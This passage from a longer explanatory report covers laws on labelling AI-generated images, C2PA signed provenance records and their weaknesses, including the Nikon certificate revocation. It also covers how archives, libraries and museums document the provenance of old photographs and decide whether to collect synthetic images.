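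Article 50 requires these marks to be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but does not prescribe a method. The EU's voluntary code of practice is meant to fill in the details. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked companies to combine several kinds of mark because no single one was good enough. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) announced the company's decision in July. OpenAI already combines SynthID with C2PA, a signed record of an image's origin attached to the file.

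People who publish synthetic images have a separate duty under Article 50. They must disclose a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fake photograph of a named street in 1910 seems to fit this definition, but an invented market in no particular town may not. The duty does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist who posts a market scene for fun can therefore leave out a "made with AI" note, though the company behind the generator must still mark the file. The people who run anonymous Facebook pages that earn money from fake images of Holocaust victims have a much weaker claim to this exception, but regulators would first have to find them.

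It is also unclear whether restored photographs must be marked. Image-generator companies don't have to mark standard edits or changes that do not substantially alter the original. This exemption probably covers repairing a scratch on a plain backdrop but not inventing detail in a blurred face.

China's rules give platforms a larger role. A platform must look for a hidden label in the file's metadata and tell viewers if it finds one. If it finds no label but the uploader says the picture is synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader says nothing but the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the picture as suspected AI content. These levels of certainty are sensible because they do not force the platform to choose between "real" and "fake".

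California's law applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, so it leaves out many small companies. The free checking tool it requires is the most useful part of the law for historians. According to Maldita.es, such legal requirements were one reason for developing watermarks.

### Artistic work and images already in circulation

The EU's disclosure rule is looser for art. If a deepfake is part of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, its publisher must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A museum could probably do this with a line in the caption beside an AI reconstruction. The company that provides the image generator must still add the machine-readable mark. A convincing fake photograph of 1910 would not count as obviously artistic just because its maker considered it art.

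China has no general exception for art, but a user can ask a generator company for a file without the visible label. The user is then responsible for labelling it, and the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months. California exempts services that offer only their own films, television programmes or games.

Neither Article 50 nor California's law requires companies to mark pictures their generators have already made. China's rules come closest to covering old pictures, because a platform could label one as suspected AI content when somebody uploads it again. But if the file has no hidden label and the uploader doesn't disclose that the picture is AI-generated, the platform has to rely on a detector, and detectors are least reliable for pictures that have circulated for a long time.

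## C2PA: signed records of where an image came from

Because it is so hard to show that a picture is synthetic, some photographers and publishers try instead to prove that their own pictures are genuine. The main standard for this is C2PA, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Cameras, editing programs and image generators that support C2PA can attach a signed record of where the image came from to its file, and checking programs display this record as Content Credentials. The record is good at revealing later changes to the file, but in July 2026 only about one in 450 images in a sample from news sites had one, and social networks often remove it. It also does little for old photographs, because a scan can have a valid record even if the original print is fake.

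### Proving that a picture is real

Quinn (2025), the director of IPTC, argues that "proving what's real is easier than detecting what's fake". Detection is hard because forgers try to hide the traces of AI, while honest photographers have good reason to help prove their images are real. Checking a signature also gives a definite answer, whereas detection gives only a probability.

The idea of recording where an image came from is older than modern image generators. The human rights organisation WITNESS and its partners began building tools for trustworthy photographs and video about fifteen years ago, according to Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. People were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as false, an early form of the "liar's dividend" that Makhortykh fears for photographs of the Holocaust. WITNESS discussed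 the idea with large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but Gregory thinks it was too early. By March 2024 the BBC was using C2PA to show audiences how its journalists knew what they reported, according to Marcus (2024), in *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*.

### The parts of a record

A C2PA record starts with statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. They can include the camera model, the location and a small copy of the image. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion, and every record must contain two of them. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the record to the file.

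That tie is a hash, a short number that a program calculates from the file's data. Suppose a picture has only four pixels, with brightness values of 120, 80, 200 and 50. A toy hash could multiply each value by its position, add the results and keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

1 × 120 + 2 × 80 + 3 × 200 + 4 × 50 = 1,080, which leaves a remainder of 13

If someone brightens the second pixel from 80 to 81, the remainder becomes 15, and a checking program can detect that the file has changed. With this toy hash, a forger could avoid detection by brightening the first pixel by two units and darkening the second by one, which leaves the remainder at 13. Real hash functions are designed so that nobody can find such a change in practice.

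A forger could still alter the picture and write a new record with a new hash, so the record also needs a digital signature. The signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret. The camera or program uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the record. Anyone with the other key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature, and the check fails if any statement in the record has changed.

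Forgers can make keys too, so a valid signature from an unknown key proves little. The signer includes a certificate, in which an outside organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the key. Web browsers check websites with the same type of certificate. C2PA keeps a trust list that mostly names certificate authorities rather than individual signers, and checking programs should accept the certificates those authorities issue.

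Certificates expire, usually long before people stop needing the photograph. A time-stamping service can solve this by signing the record with the date, which shows that the signature was made before the certificate expired. The photograph's owner can add a time-stamp later, but only while the certificate is valid.

### From a camera to a website

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a street market in 2026 with a camera that supports C2PA.

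1. The camera saves the picture with a record of its model and the time, adds the hash and signs the record. The newspaper's picture editor can check that the signature came from a camera and that the file has not changed since.
2. The picture editor crops the photograph and brightens the shadows. The camera's hash does not match the new version, so the editing program adds a second record with its own hash and signature. This record lists the changes and refers to the camera's record as its "parent".
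3. The newspaper signs the picture again when it publishes it. A reader who downloads the file can follow its history back to the camera, and can check that this is the version the newspaper released.
4. The reader posts the picture on a social network, which makes a smaller copy without the record. Other users see a market scene with no history.

At the second step, a reader has to trust the editing program to list its changes correctly, because the camera's hash can show only that something changed. The history may also be missing steps, since C2PA accepts that people sometimes modify a picture without updating its record. It says viewers can then rely on the most recent signer.

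If the social network had kept the old record, a checking program would have reported that the file no longer matched it. Resizing or compressing a picture is enough to cause this, so a mismatch is not necessarily cause for alarm. Removing the record is worse, because the photograph then looks the same as one that never had a record.

Users can remove a record without meaning to. The Decoder found that a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora kept its record when saved with the site's download button, but lost it when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it, or cropping it, was enough to remove the metadata that many platforms rely on. Someone who wants to pass off a synthetic picture as genuine can remove the record on purpose.

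A signer can store a spare copy of the record in a database. If they do, people can find it using either a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, which is a numerical description that stays similar when someone resizes the image. Neither method works without the stored copy. Fingerprints can also match a different picture that is nearly identical, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

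### Cameras, phones and image generators

More than 300 organisations and individuals take part in C2PA, but membership is a poor measure of how widely it is used. The Leica SL3-S camera has signed photographs since January 2025, according to EliteContentMarketer's *AI Image Generation Statistics 2026* (2026). Nikon followed in August 2025 with a service for its Z6III, mainly for news organisations and for creators who need a high level of trust. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that in December 2026 Sony opened Camera Verify, its service for sharing proof that a camera took a picture, to individual photographers.

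Google has built C2PA into the camera and photo editor on its Pixel phones. Apple instead introduced its own system with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. OpenAI's tools and Google's Gemini also attach C2PA records to their pictures, identifying them as AI-generated.

PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (June 2025) complained that virtually no photographs published online carried the record. It blamed companies for concentrating on AI images instead of adding records to all new photographs.

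### Records on news sites

The most quoted figure is that fewer than 1% of news images or videos carry C2PA records. EliteContentMarketer attributes it to a 2026 Reuters Institute report and notes that the estimate has no stated method. A direct count by IPTC is better evidence and gives a lower figure. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had found records on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), mostly from news sites around the world.

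Thirteen of the 15 records were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a website compresses the picture again. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, which supports PetaPixel's complaint. Four of the images were on IPTC's own website, so the share at ordinary news publishers was even smaller.

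The count does not measure how many photographers sign their pictures, because a newspaper's website may remove the record before readers see it. The share had risen from 0.09% in May, but with so few images the rise could easily be chance.

### Tests of social networks

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. All eight removed the record, according to the copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open.

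In the same month, Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labelled just over 30% of the 516 AI images and videos it had posted on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

Some of these failures happened even though the generator had attached a record. IPTC noted that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's records but not Google's, although both companies use C2PA. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some images from Meta AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. Meta AI marks its images with a simpler, unsigned tag that the other platforms apparently don't read.

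These audits measured labels, and a platform can read a record, show a label and still delete the record. They also used only AI material, and no one seems to have published a similar test with signed photographs from cameras. Platforms that delete records from synthetic pictures probably delete them from genuine ones too. California's labelling law will require large platforms to show such records from January 2027, so results there could soon improve.

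### Nikon's revoked certificates

Within weeks of the launch of Nikon's service, the photographer Adam Horshack used the Z6III's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one, to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. At first he used a photograph of a screenshot. He then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's file format and made the camera sign it the same way. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the result was an exact digital copy of the AI image with a valid record.

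Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The pause only stopped new users from installing certificates, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the false images. Revoking a certificate protects viewers only if their checking program looks for revocations.

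Revocation can also cast doubt on genuine photographs signed with the same certificates. The coalition's security guidance allows an authority to revoke only the signatures from a certain period, which C2PA identifies by their time-stamps. This works well if someone steals a key on a known date. It would not have helped much here, because the fault seems to have been there from the start, so genuine photographs and fakes could have been signed during the same period.

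### Signing at the sensor

Apple (2026) argues that C2PA attaches its record too late. If a camera signs a picture after its software has processed it, someone who controls the software can substitute another picture before the camera signs. In Apple's Reference mode, which photographers have to switch on, the sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can change it. Apple's servers later check this signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result.

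Apple also records the earliest and latest times a photograph could have been taken. The phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the shot. If the two times are 10:02 and 10:14, the photographer must have taken the picture between them. A future historian would find these times more useful than one from an ordinary camera's clock, which the owner can set to any date.

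Apple calls the signed raw data a "digital negative", but it may not last as long as a film negative. Gregory explains that the phone moves it to the deleted photos once Apple's servers have produced the picture, and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. The finished Reference Image remains, but historians usually wouldn't be able to go back to the raw data.

Signing at the sensor should prevent the trick that worked on Nikon's camera, but it does not by itself stop someone from photographing a synthetic picture on a screen. Developers raised this objection in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple checks the raw data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that the company's technical paper does not specify whether these checks cover photographs of screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a depth check that can verify that the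 camera was facing a three-dimensional subject instead of a flat image. An archivist's legitimate copy of an old print would also fail this check, because the print is flat.

### Scans of old photographs

A C2PA record for a photograph from 1910 starts with the scan, because nobody could digitally sign a photograph then. Suppose a town archive scans a print of a market and signs the file on 5 December 2026. The record can show which archive or scanning program signed the file, when it did so, and whether anyone has changed the file since. It cannot show who took the photograph, whether the market took place in 1910, or whether the print is a photograph. If a forger had printed a synthetic market scene on old paper and given it to the archive, the signature would still be valid and every statement about the scan could still be true.

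The Library of Congress could sign its scan of the Grant montage in the same way, and the signature would be accurate. A historian would learn far more from the catalogue note, where the Library identifies the picture as a montage. A signed record could include the note, but readers would then be relying on the Library's research, and the signature would only confirm that the note came from the Library.

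Signing a scan still has some value. If someone later recolours the market or adds a person, anyone with the archive's signed file can show which version came from the archive. Museums can already sign scans with some commercial software, and blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) describes one example.

A time-stamp also provides what C2PA calls "proof of existence". A scan with a time-stamp from 2026 cannot have come from a generator released in 2040. But convincing image generators already existed in 2026, so the time-stamp does not rule out a fake made in or before that year. A dated entry in a printed catalogue from 1980 is much stronger evidence.

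It would also be a mistake to treat an old photograph as suspicious because it has no record. Suppose a researcher finds 1,000 old-looking pictures online, of which 900 are genuine and 100 synthetic. Hardly any archive has signed its scans, so perhaps one of the genuine pictures has a record. Some generators add records automatically, and perhaps 20 of the synthetic pictures have kept theirs:

| | With a record | Without a record | Total |
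|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 21 | 979 | 1,000 |

About 92% of the pictures without a record are genuine, compared with 90% of the whole collection. With these numbers, a missing record is very slight evidence that a picture is genuine. An existing record can still be very useful, because OpenAI's signature on a "photograph of 1910" is enough to show that the picture is synthetic.

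This could change for photographs of the present. If most cameras eventually sign their pictures, historians in 2076 may start to distrust unsigned ones from the 2030s. They would then tend to reject pictures by people who owned cheaper cameras that didn't sign them, or who removed the record for their own safety.

### Trust lists, privacy and false assurance

Critics object that the trust list gives a private coalition a lot of power over which signers are trusted. A checking program may warn users about a signer only because its certificate authority is not on the list. IPTC counts these signers separately and notes that they are often legitimate.

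C2PA replies that certificates have worked on the web for decades and that any authority meeting its published requirements can join the list. Organisations can also extend the list for their own use. This is a reasonable answer for large companies, but a small archive is unlikely to run its own certificate authority. It will probably depend on a software company's certificate or pay for one. The Nikon case also shows that an approved certificate does not guarantee that the camera works properly.

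In a report, the World Privacy Forum warns that cameras and other products can automatically add the exact location and details about the creator to a picture's record, and that this information stays with the picture when it is shared. It also examines ways of linking the records to commercial and government identity systems. This could endanger someone who photographs a protest.

C2PA (2026) replies that signing is optional, and "strongly" encourages companies to let people choose what the record includes. The standard also lets someone remove a statement later if the record discloses the removal. But companies don't have to offer that choice, and photographers may not know what their camera has recorded. Apple's system avoids location data and puts the same signature on every Reference Image, so that outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Developers quoted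 by InfoQ objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Both approaches can leave historians without the photographer's name and location, which are among the things they most want to know.

The objection most relevant to old photographs is that people may take a valid signature as proof that a picture is true. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles, some with a provenance label beside the picture. The labels made the pictures seem more credible and increased trust in the publisher. That helps publishers of genuine photographs, but a signed scan of a forgery might gain credibility in the same way.

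The coalition has never promised that signed pictures are true. It describes the records as a complement to fact-checking, and IPTC tells publishers that programs reading them do not check whether a picture was made with AI. These statements answer the charge that the standard itself is misleading, but most people who see a label will not have read the standard. A plainer label, such as "Scanned by the town archive in 2026; date of print not verified", would make them less likely to assume that a signed picture is true.

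## What archives, libraries and museums can do

A digital signature on a scan authenticates only the scan, so checking whether a photograph from 1910 is genuine still depends on the archive that holds it. Archives can often show where a photograph came from and who has kept it since, and this evidence remains useful however realistic synthetic images become. It is much weaker for digital files that never had a physical original, and copies on the web rarely include it. Professional bodies published new guidance in 2025 and 2026, mostly on how to question and describe AI material, but none seems to have settled whether archives should collect synthetic images.

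### Why people trust archives

*Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), from a group led by the Library of Congress, makes the case for relying on institutions. It calls trust "the essential currency" of libraries, archives and museums, meaning trust that an item matches its catalogue description, not that its contents are true. For example, the Library can vouch that its print of General Grant is a montage with a 1902 copyright line, and leave historians to decide what can be learned from it about Grant.

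This trust depends on a few long-established practices. Archivists record an item's provenance, and they keep papers and pictures from one family or office together instead of mixing them with others on the same subject. They also try to preserve the original order, the arrangement the creator or owner gave the items, because an item's neighbours can help to date and explain it. The chain of custody is the documented history of who has held an item. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued in 1937 that this history leaves archives "free from the suspicion of having been tampered with".

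Researchers can trace a well-documented object through letters, early sketches, exhibition catalogues and sales ledgers. In the keynote *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems* (Encoding the Past, 2026), Sternfeld gives the example of Jean-Léon Gérôme's painting *Lion on the Watch*, whose full history the Getty Research Institute reconstructed. To forge such a history, someone would have to fake entries in many books that other people hold.

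Digital files need one more safeguard, because anyone can change them without leaving a visible trace. Archivists call a file's unchanged state fixity and check it with a checksum, a number that works like the hashes in C2PA records. At the lowest level of a widely used American scale, which Murray and Sternfeld describe, archives create and check these numbers. At higher levels, they check them whenever they move or copy a file, keep a log of the checks and repair damaged files.

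### From a donated album to a catalogue entry

Suppose a woman offers a town archive her grandfather's album of 60 prints, which show the town between about 1905 and 1914.

1. The archivist asks who took the pictures, who has kept the album, and whether anyone has added or replaced prints.
2. The donor signs a deed of gift. The archivist enters the album in the accession register, the archive's list of everything it has received, with a number, a date and the donor's name.
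3. A volunteer photographs every page before anyone removes a print. Print 23 shows a market and has no caption, but it sits between two prints captioned "Whit Monday 1910", and the same striped awning appears in all three.
4. A conservator examines the paper and finds a studio's stamp on the back of print 23. The archivist finds the studio in a trade directory for 1909.
5. A technician scans the prints, notes the scanner and its settings, calculates a checksum for each file and stores two copies in different buildings.
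6. The cataloguer writes: "Market, probably Whit Monday 1910. Date inferred from neighbouring prints. Photographer unknown; studio stamp on back."
7. Software recalculates the checksums every year. If one copy no longer matches, staff replace it with the other.

The entry is useful partly because it states what the archivists don't know. It also depends on the third step, since sorting the prints into "markets" and "churches" first would have destroyed the best evidence for the date.

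The archive itself can document the chain of custody only from the second step. For the previous century it relies on the donor's account, which the stamp and the directory independently support to some extent. The checksums begin even later, and a scan of a forged print would pass every annual check. But a forger would have needed the album, suitable old paper and some skill, a lot more than someone needs to post a picture on Facebook.

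### Where the records run out

If the family threw the album away and the donor brings 60 scans on a memory stick, the archivist has no paper or stamp to examine, and the file dates may show only when someone last copied the files. A cousin may have sharpened the faces with an app years ago without telling anyone. The archivist's best hope is an older copy, such as a scan the donor emailed to a relative in 2012. If that email still exists, it shows that the scan was made long before any generator could have invented the scene.

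An archive's chain of custody for a picture gathered from the web starts with the download. Saving the whole page, with its address and the date, at least shows that the picture was online by then and what caption it had. A page saved in 2015 is therefore good evidence that the pictures on it were not made by a modern image generator.

Old catalogues have gaps too. An accession register may list only "box of photographs, 62 items, 1974". If the box now contains 63, the archivist knows that somebody has added a print but not which one. Even a matching count would not show that a particular print was there in 1974.

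Murray and Sternfeld write that provenance held in an archive's own systems "does not travel well" once people share copies. This is probably the largest weakness and the one archives can do least about. A checksum cannot reconnect a resized copy with its catalogue entry. An archive can print its name and the catalogue number in the margin of every copy it releases. This label is crude and easy to crop off, but it survives a screenshot.

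The same white paper says that public doubt has "not yet encroached upon heritage repositories". This looks too optimistic, since the Auschwitz museum's spokesman had already described commenters dismissing the museum's own photographs as AI-generated. By August a draft from American federal agencies described growing doubt about collections among their users, though neither document gives figures.

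An institution might also alter its own holdings, by accident or under political pressure. David King could expose Soviet retouching only because unaltered copies existed abroad. Project ARCHANGEL, a British study that ran from 2017 to 2019, tried to build a similar protection for digital records. Several institutions shared a ledger of file signatures, so that each could see if another's file had changed. The system worked on a small collection of videos, but the technology limited the test to 256 minutes of material, and every partner needed staff and equipment to maintain the system. A small institution could get some of the same protection at almost no cost by sending a list of checksums to a neighbouring archive once a year.

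### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

The Library of Congress began by asking whether C2PA could help. In January 2025 it formed a group of government bodies and heritage institutions, which collected possible uses. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists some of these, including handling donated files that already have C2PA records and certifying copies that an archive sends to researchers. A reader commented that attackers could forge or remove the records and that simpler methods existed. The Library replied that C2PA was "not the only way", and by February 2026 the group had widened its work to other methods.

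A toolkit released in April 2026 covers the questions in the first step of the album example. Trust in Archives Initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) announced questions for establishing whether material is authentic before an archive accepts it, and standard terms for describing AI-generated and AI-altered items. The initiative brings together archivists, film researchers and technologists, and concentrates on film, video and sound. Bedoya Huerta (2026), in *Trust in Archives Initiative*, says that the questions also cover material already in an archive, and that smaller archives should be able to use them before they can afford provenance systems. This order of priorities is sensible, because a town archive can start asking donors about editing apps right away.

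The most detailed advice on description comes from the Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), a group of American agencies that sets standards for digitisation. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft published for comment in August, suggests three categories. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the album.

| Category | What the AI did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Supported a person's work without substantially changing the content | Correcting the exposure of a scan |
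| AI-modified | Materially changed an item that already existed | Filling in a torn corner |
| AI-generated | Produced all or much of the content | Making a new market scene from a prompt |

An archive should record at least that AI was involved, what it did, and which person or program was responsible. More advanced archives would also record the model and its version. The draft suggests it may also be worth recording when no AI was involved, which would help researchers in 2076.

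The first two categories can be hard to tell apart. FADGI lists noise reduction as AI assistance, but software can treat a thin bracelet as noise and remove it, as some upscaling tools seem to have done with Umm Kulthum's jewellery. The category therefore has to depend on what the software changed, which someone has to check by comparing the two versions.

A better idea in the draft is to separate facts the archive has verified, statements from a named source, and information nobody can check. For print 23, the archive has verified that the scan matches its checksum. The donor says her grandfather owned the album. Nobody can confirm the photographer's name.

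Archives can follow the draft without buying new technology. Its four levels run from planning to testing whether the plan works, and an archive can reach the top level without outside signatures. Many archives already record events such as scanning and file conversion in a standard format called PREMIS, and the draft shows how to add AI to those records. The draft is voluntary and does not specify which synthetic images archives should accept or refuse.

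The Society of American Archivists, the main professional body for archivists in the United States, is at an earlier stage. In *Establish the AI Task Force (AITF)*, Clemens, Diaz and colleagues (2026) told the society's council that it "must establish guidelines" on AI. The task force is meant to help archivists decide how to adopt AI, so it may offer little guidance on synthetic images that arrive in donations.

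### Documentary films

Film-makers are among the heaviest users of archives, and a documentary can make a synthetic picture look well sourced. Stephanie Jenkins, who finds historical material for documentaries, discovered that producers had begun using AI to make false historical footage and images, with little or no disclosure (Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*). The Archival Producers Alliance, which she co-founded in 2023, published guidelines on generative AI in September 2024.

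*As Documentary Producers Release Guidelines for Generative AI, a Multi-Year Initiative Begins* (The Hollywood Reporter India) describes guidelines that encourage film-makers to use primary sources and set out how to use AI ethically. The Producers Guild of America (2025) adds that producers need to know how AI material affects their insurance, when to involve a lawyer, and what to keep track of as they generate it. The notes they keep could be valuable to historians if somebody deposits them in an archive with the film.

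The guidelines are voluntary, but an archive can set binding terms when it licenses material. The Trust in Archives Initiative has written two sets of terms for this purpose. One prohibits AI use. The other, according to Bedoya Huerta, allows limited use with disclosure, review and the archive's approval. An archive could then object if a director used AI to animate its photograph of a market. The terms would not bind someone who copied the photograph from the finished film, and archives have much less control over pictures that are out of copyright.

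### Whether to collect synthetic images

An archive has good reasons to refuse all synthetic images. Space and staff time are limited, and archives already turn down a great deal. WNYLRC's *Archival donation acceptance policies in 2024*, advice from a library council in western New York, points out that an archive is a curated collection, not a storage service. If a synthetic market scene sits in the same catalogue as print 23, somebody will eventually copy the scene without its label, and the archive's name will make it more convincing.

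Some AI fakes may be worth keeping because they are primary sources for the 2020s. In his keynote, Sternfeld asked whether books like those of Blake Whiting deserve preserving "as artifacts of this moment in AI slop". Whiting is a fictitious AI author whose dozen or so works on archaeology and ancient history drew on established scholars without credit. The books had disappeared from Amazon within the month before the keynote, so a historian who wants to study them may already be too late. Similarly, if Facebook deletes the fake concentration-camp pictures on its platform and nobody has kept copies, later researchers will have only descriptions of images that millions of people could see.

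Some institutions may have to manage synthetic images as records. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how American agencies should apply the legal definition of a federal record to the inputs and outputs of AI. If an agency uses a synthetic "historical" picture in an official campaign, and the picture meets that definition, the agency presumably has to manage it like any other record, even if the scene never happened.

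InterPARES Trust AI, an international research project on AI and archives, does not seem to have issued a rule on synthetic images either. It runs from 2021 to 2026 and has participants in 30 countries and a working group on deciding what to acquire (Girona City Council's *InterPARES Trust Artificial Inteligence (I Trust AI)*).

The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different collections. A town archive can exclude a synthetic street scene from its photographs of the town and still keep it in a separate collection about local life online. Context matters in that second collection, because a historian can learn very little from a picture of a smiling prisoner unless the archive also keeps the post, the caption, the comments, the account's name and the date. The catalogue title should begin with "AI-generated image", and the downloadable copy should have those words in the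 margin.

Archives, libraries and museums cannot keep every synthetic image. At one megabyte each, the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports would fill about 4,000 one-terabyte drives every week. Possin's sample of 100 posts about the camps is a better model for collecting. A few hundred such samples, each with a record of how it was chosen, would probably be more useful than millions of files without such records.

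### Collections from before 2022

Some people have proposed that archives also set aside collections from before 2022, when image generators first became widely available, as a clean reference for training data. They often compare these collections to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Later steel picked up slight radioactivity from the air, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older metal, including the hulls of sunken warships. The comparison is imperfect because photographs, unlike old steel, can be copied without limit.

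Researchers could use a dated collection as a reference to test how often detectors wrongly flag genuine old prints, or to measure whether each new generator's pictures of 1910 look less like real ones. Developers could use it as training data that they never need to filter. Even a fairly small collection could help, since the model that Hataya and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the real photographs kept its variety. However, that fifth still included every category, and no archive covers the world so evenly.

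The date has to come from a source other than the uploader, because a file's own date is easy to change. A web crawl or an accession register can show that the picture existed by a certain date. For old photographs, it is sensible to use the date the archive acquired the print rather than the date it made the scan. An album acquired in 1980 is still clean if a technician scans it in 2026, as long as nobody edits the scan with AI. "Clean" means only that a generator did not make the picture, so Appert's staged scenes of the Paris Commune would also count as clean.

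A collection that stops in 2022 to keep out synthetic images has no pictures of anything built, worn or invented since. That matters little for generating a picture of a market in 1910, but a great deal for a general-purpose generator. For history, gaps in the older material are a more serious problem. Poor families owned fewer photographs, and institutions have scanned some collections long before others. A village with three surviving prints may have none online. If developers trained only on a collection that never grew, those gaps would remain, so archives would need to keep adding newly acquired items with good provenance.

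Archives bear the remaining cost. An archive with 500,000 scans online at 4 megabytes each would hold 2 terabytes of images. If 30 companies each copied the whole site every month, it would send out 60 terabytes a month. By comparison, 20,000 visitors who each opened 50 full-size scans would use 4 terabytes. Sternfeld expects the load to grow as AI agents search catalogues for researchers, journalists and lawyers, perhaps until the agents outnumber human visitors.

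The University of Virginia Library's *The University of Virginia AI Protocol* aims to avoid the "irreversible loss of control" that follows when developers train models on archival material. Once a model has been trained on a photograph, an archivist cannot remove it from the model, even if the donor asks for the photograph back. Technology companies are already offering to improve access to institutions' collections in return for training rights, according to Sternfeld. An archive that accepts could reduce the load on its website by supplying one complete copy for developers to share. It should insist that the catalogue entries stay with the pictures, because developers cannot distinguish a scan without its entry from a synthetic image.
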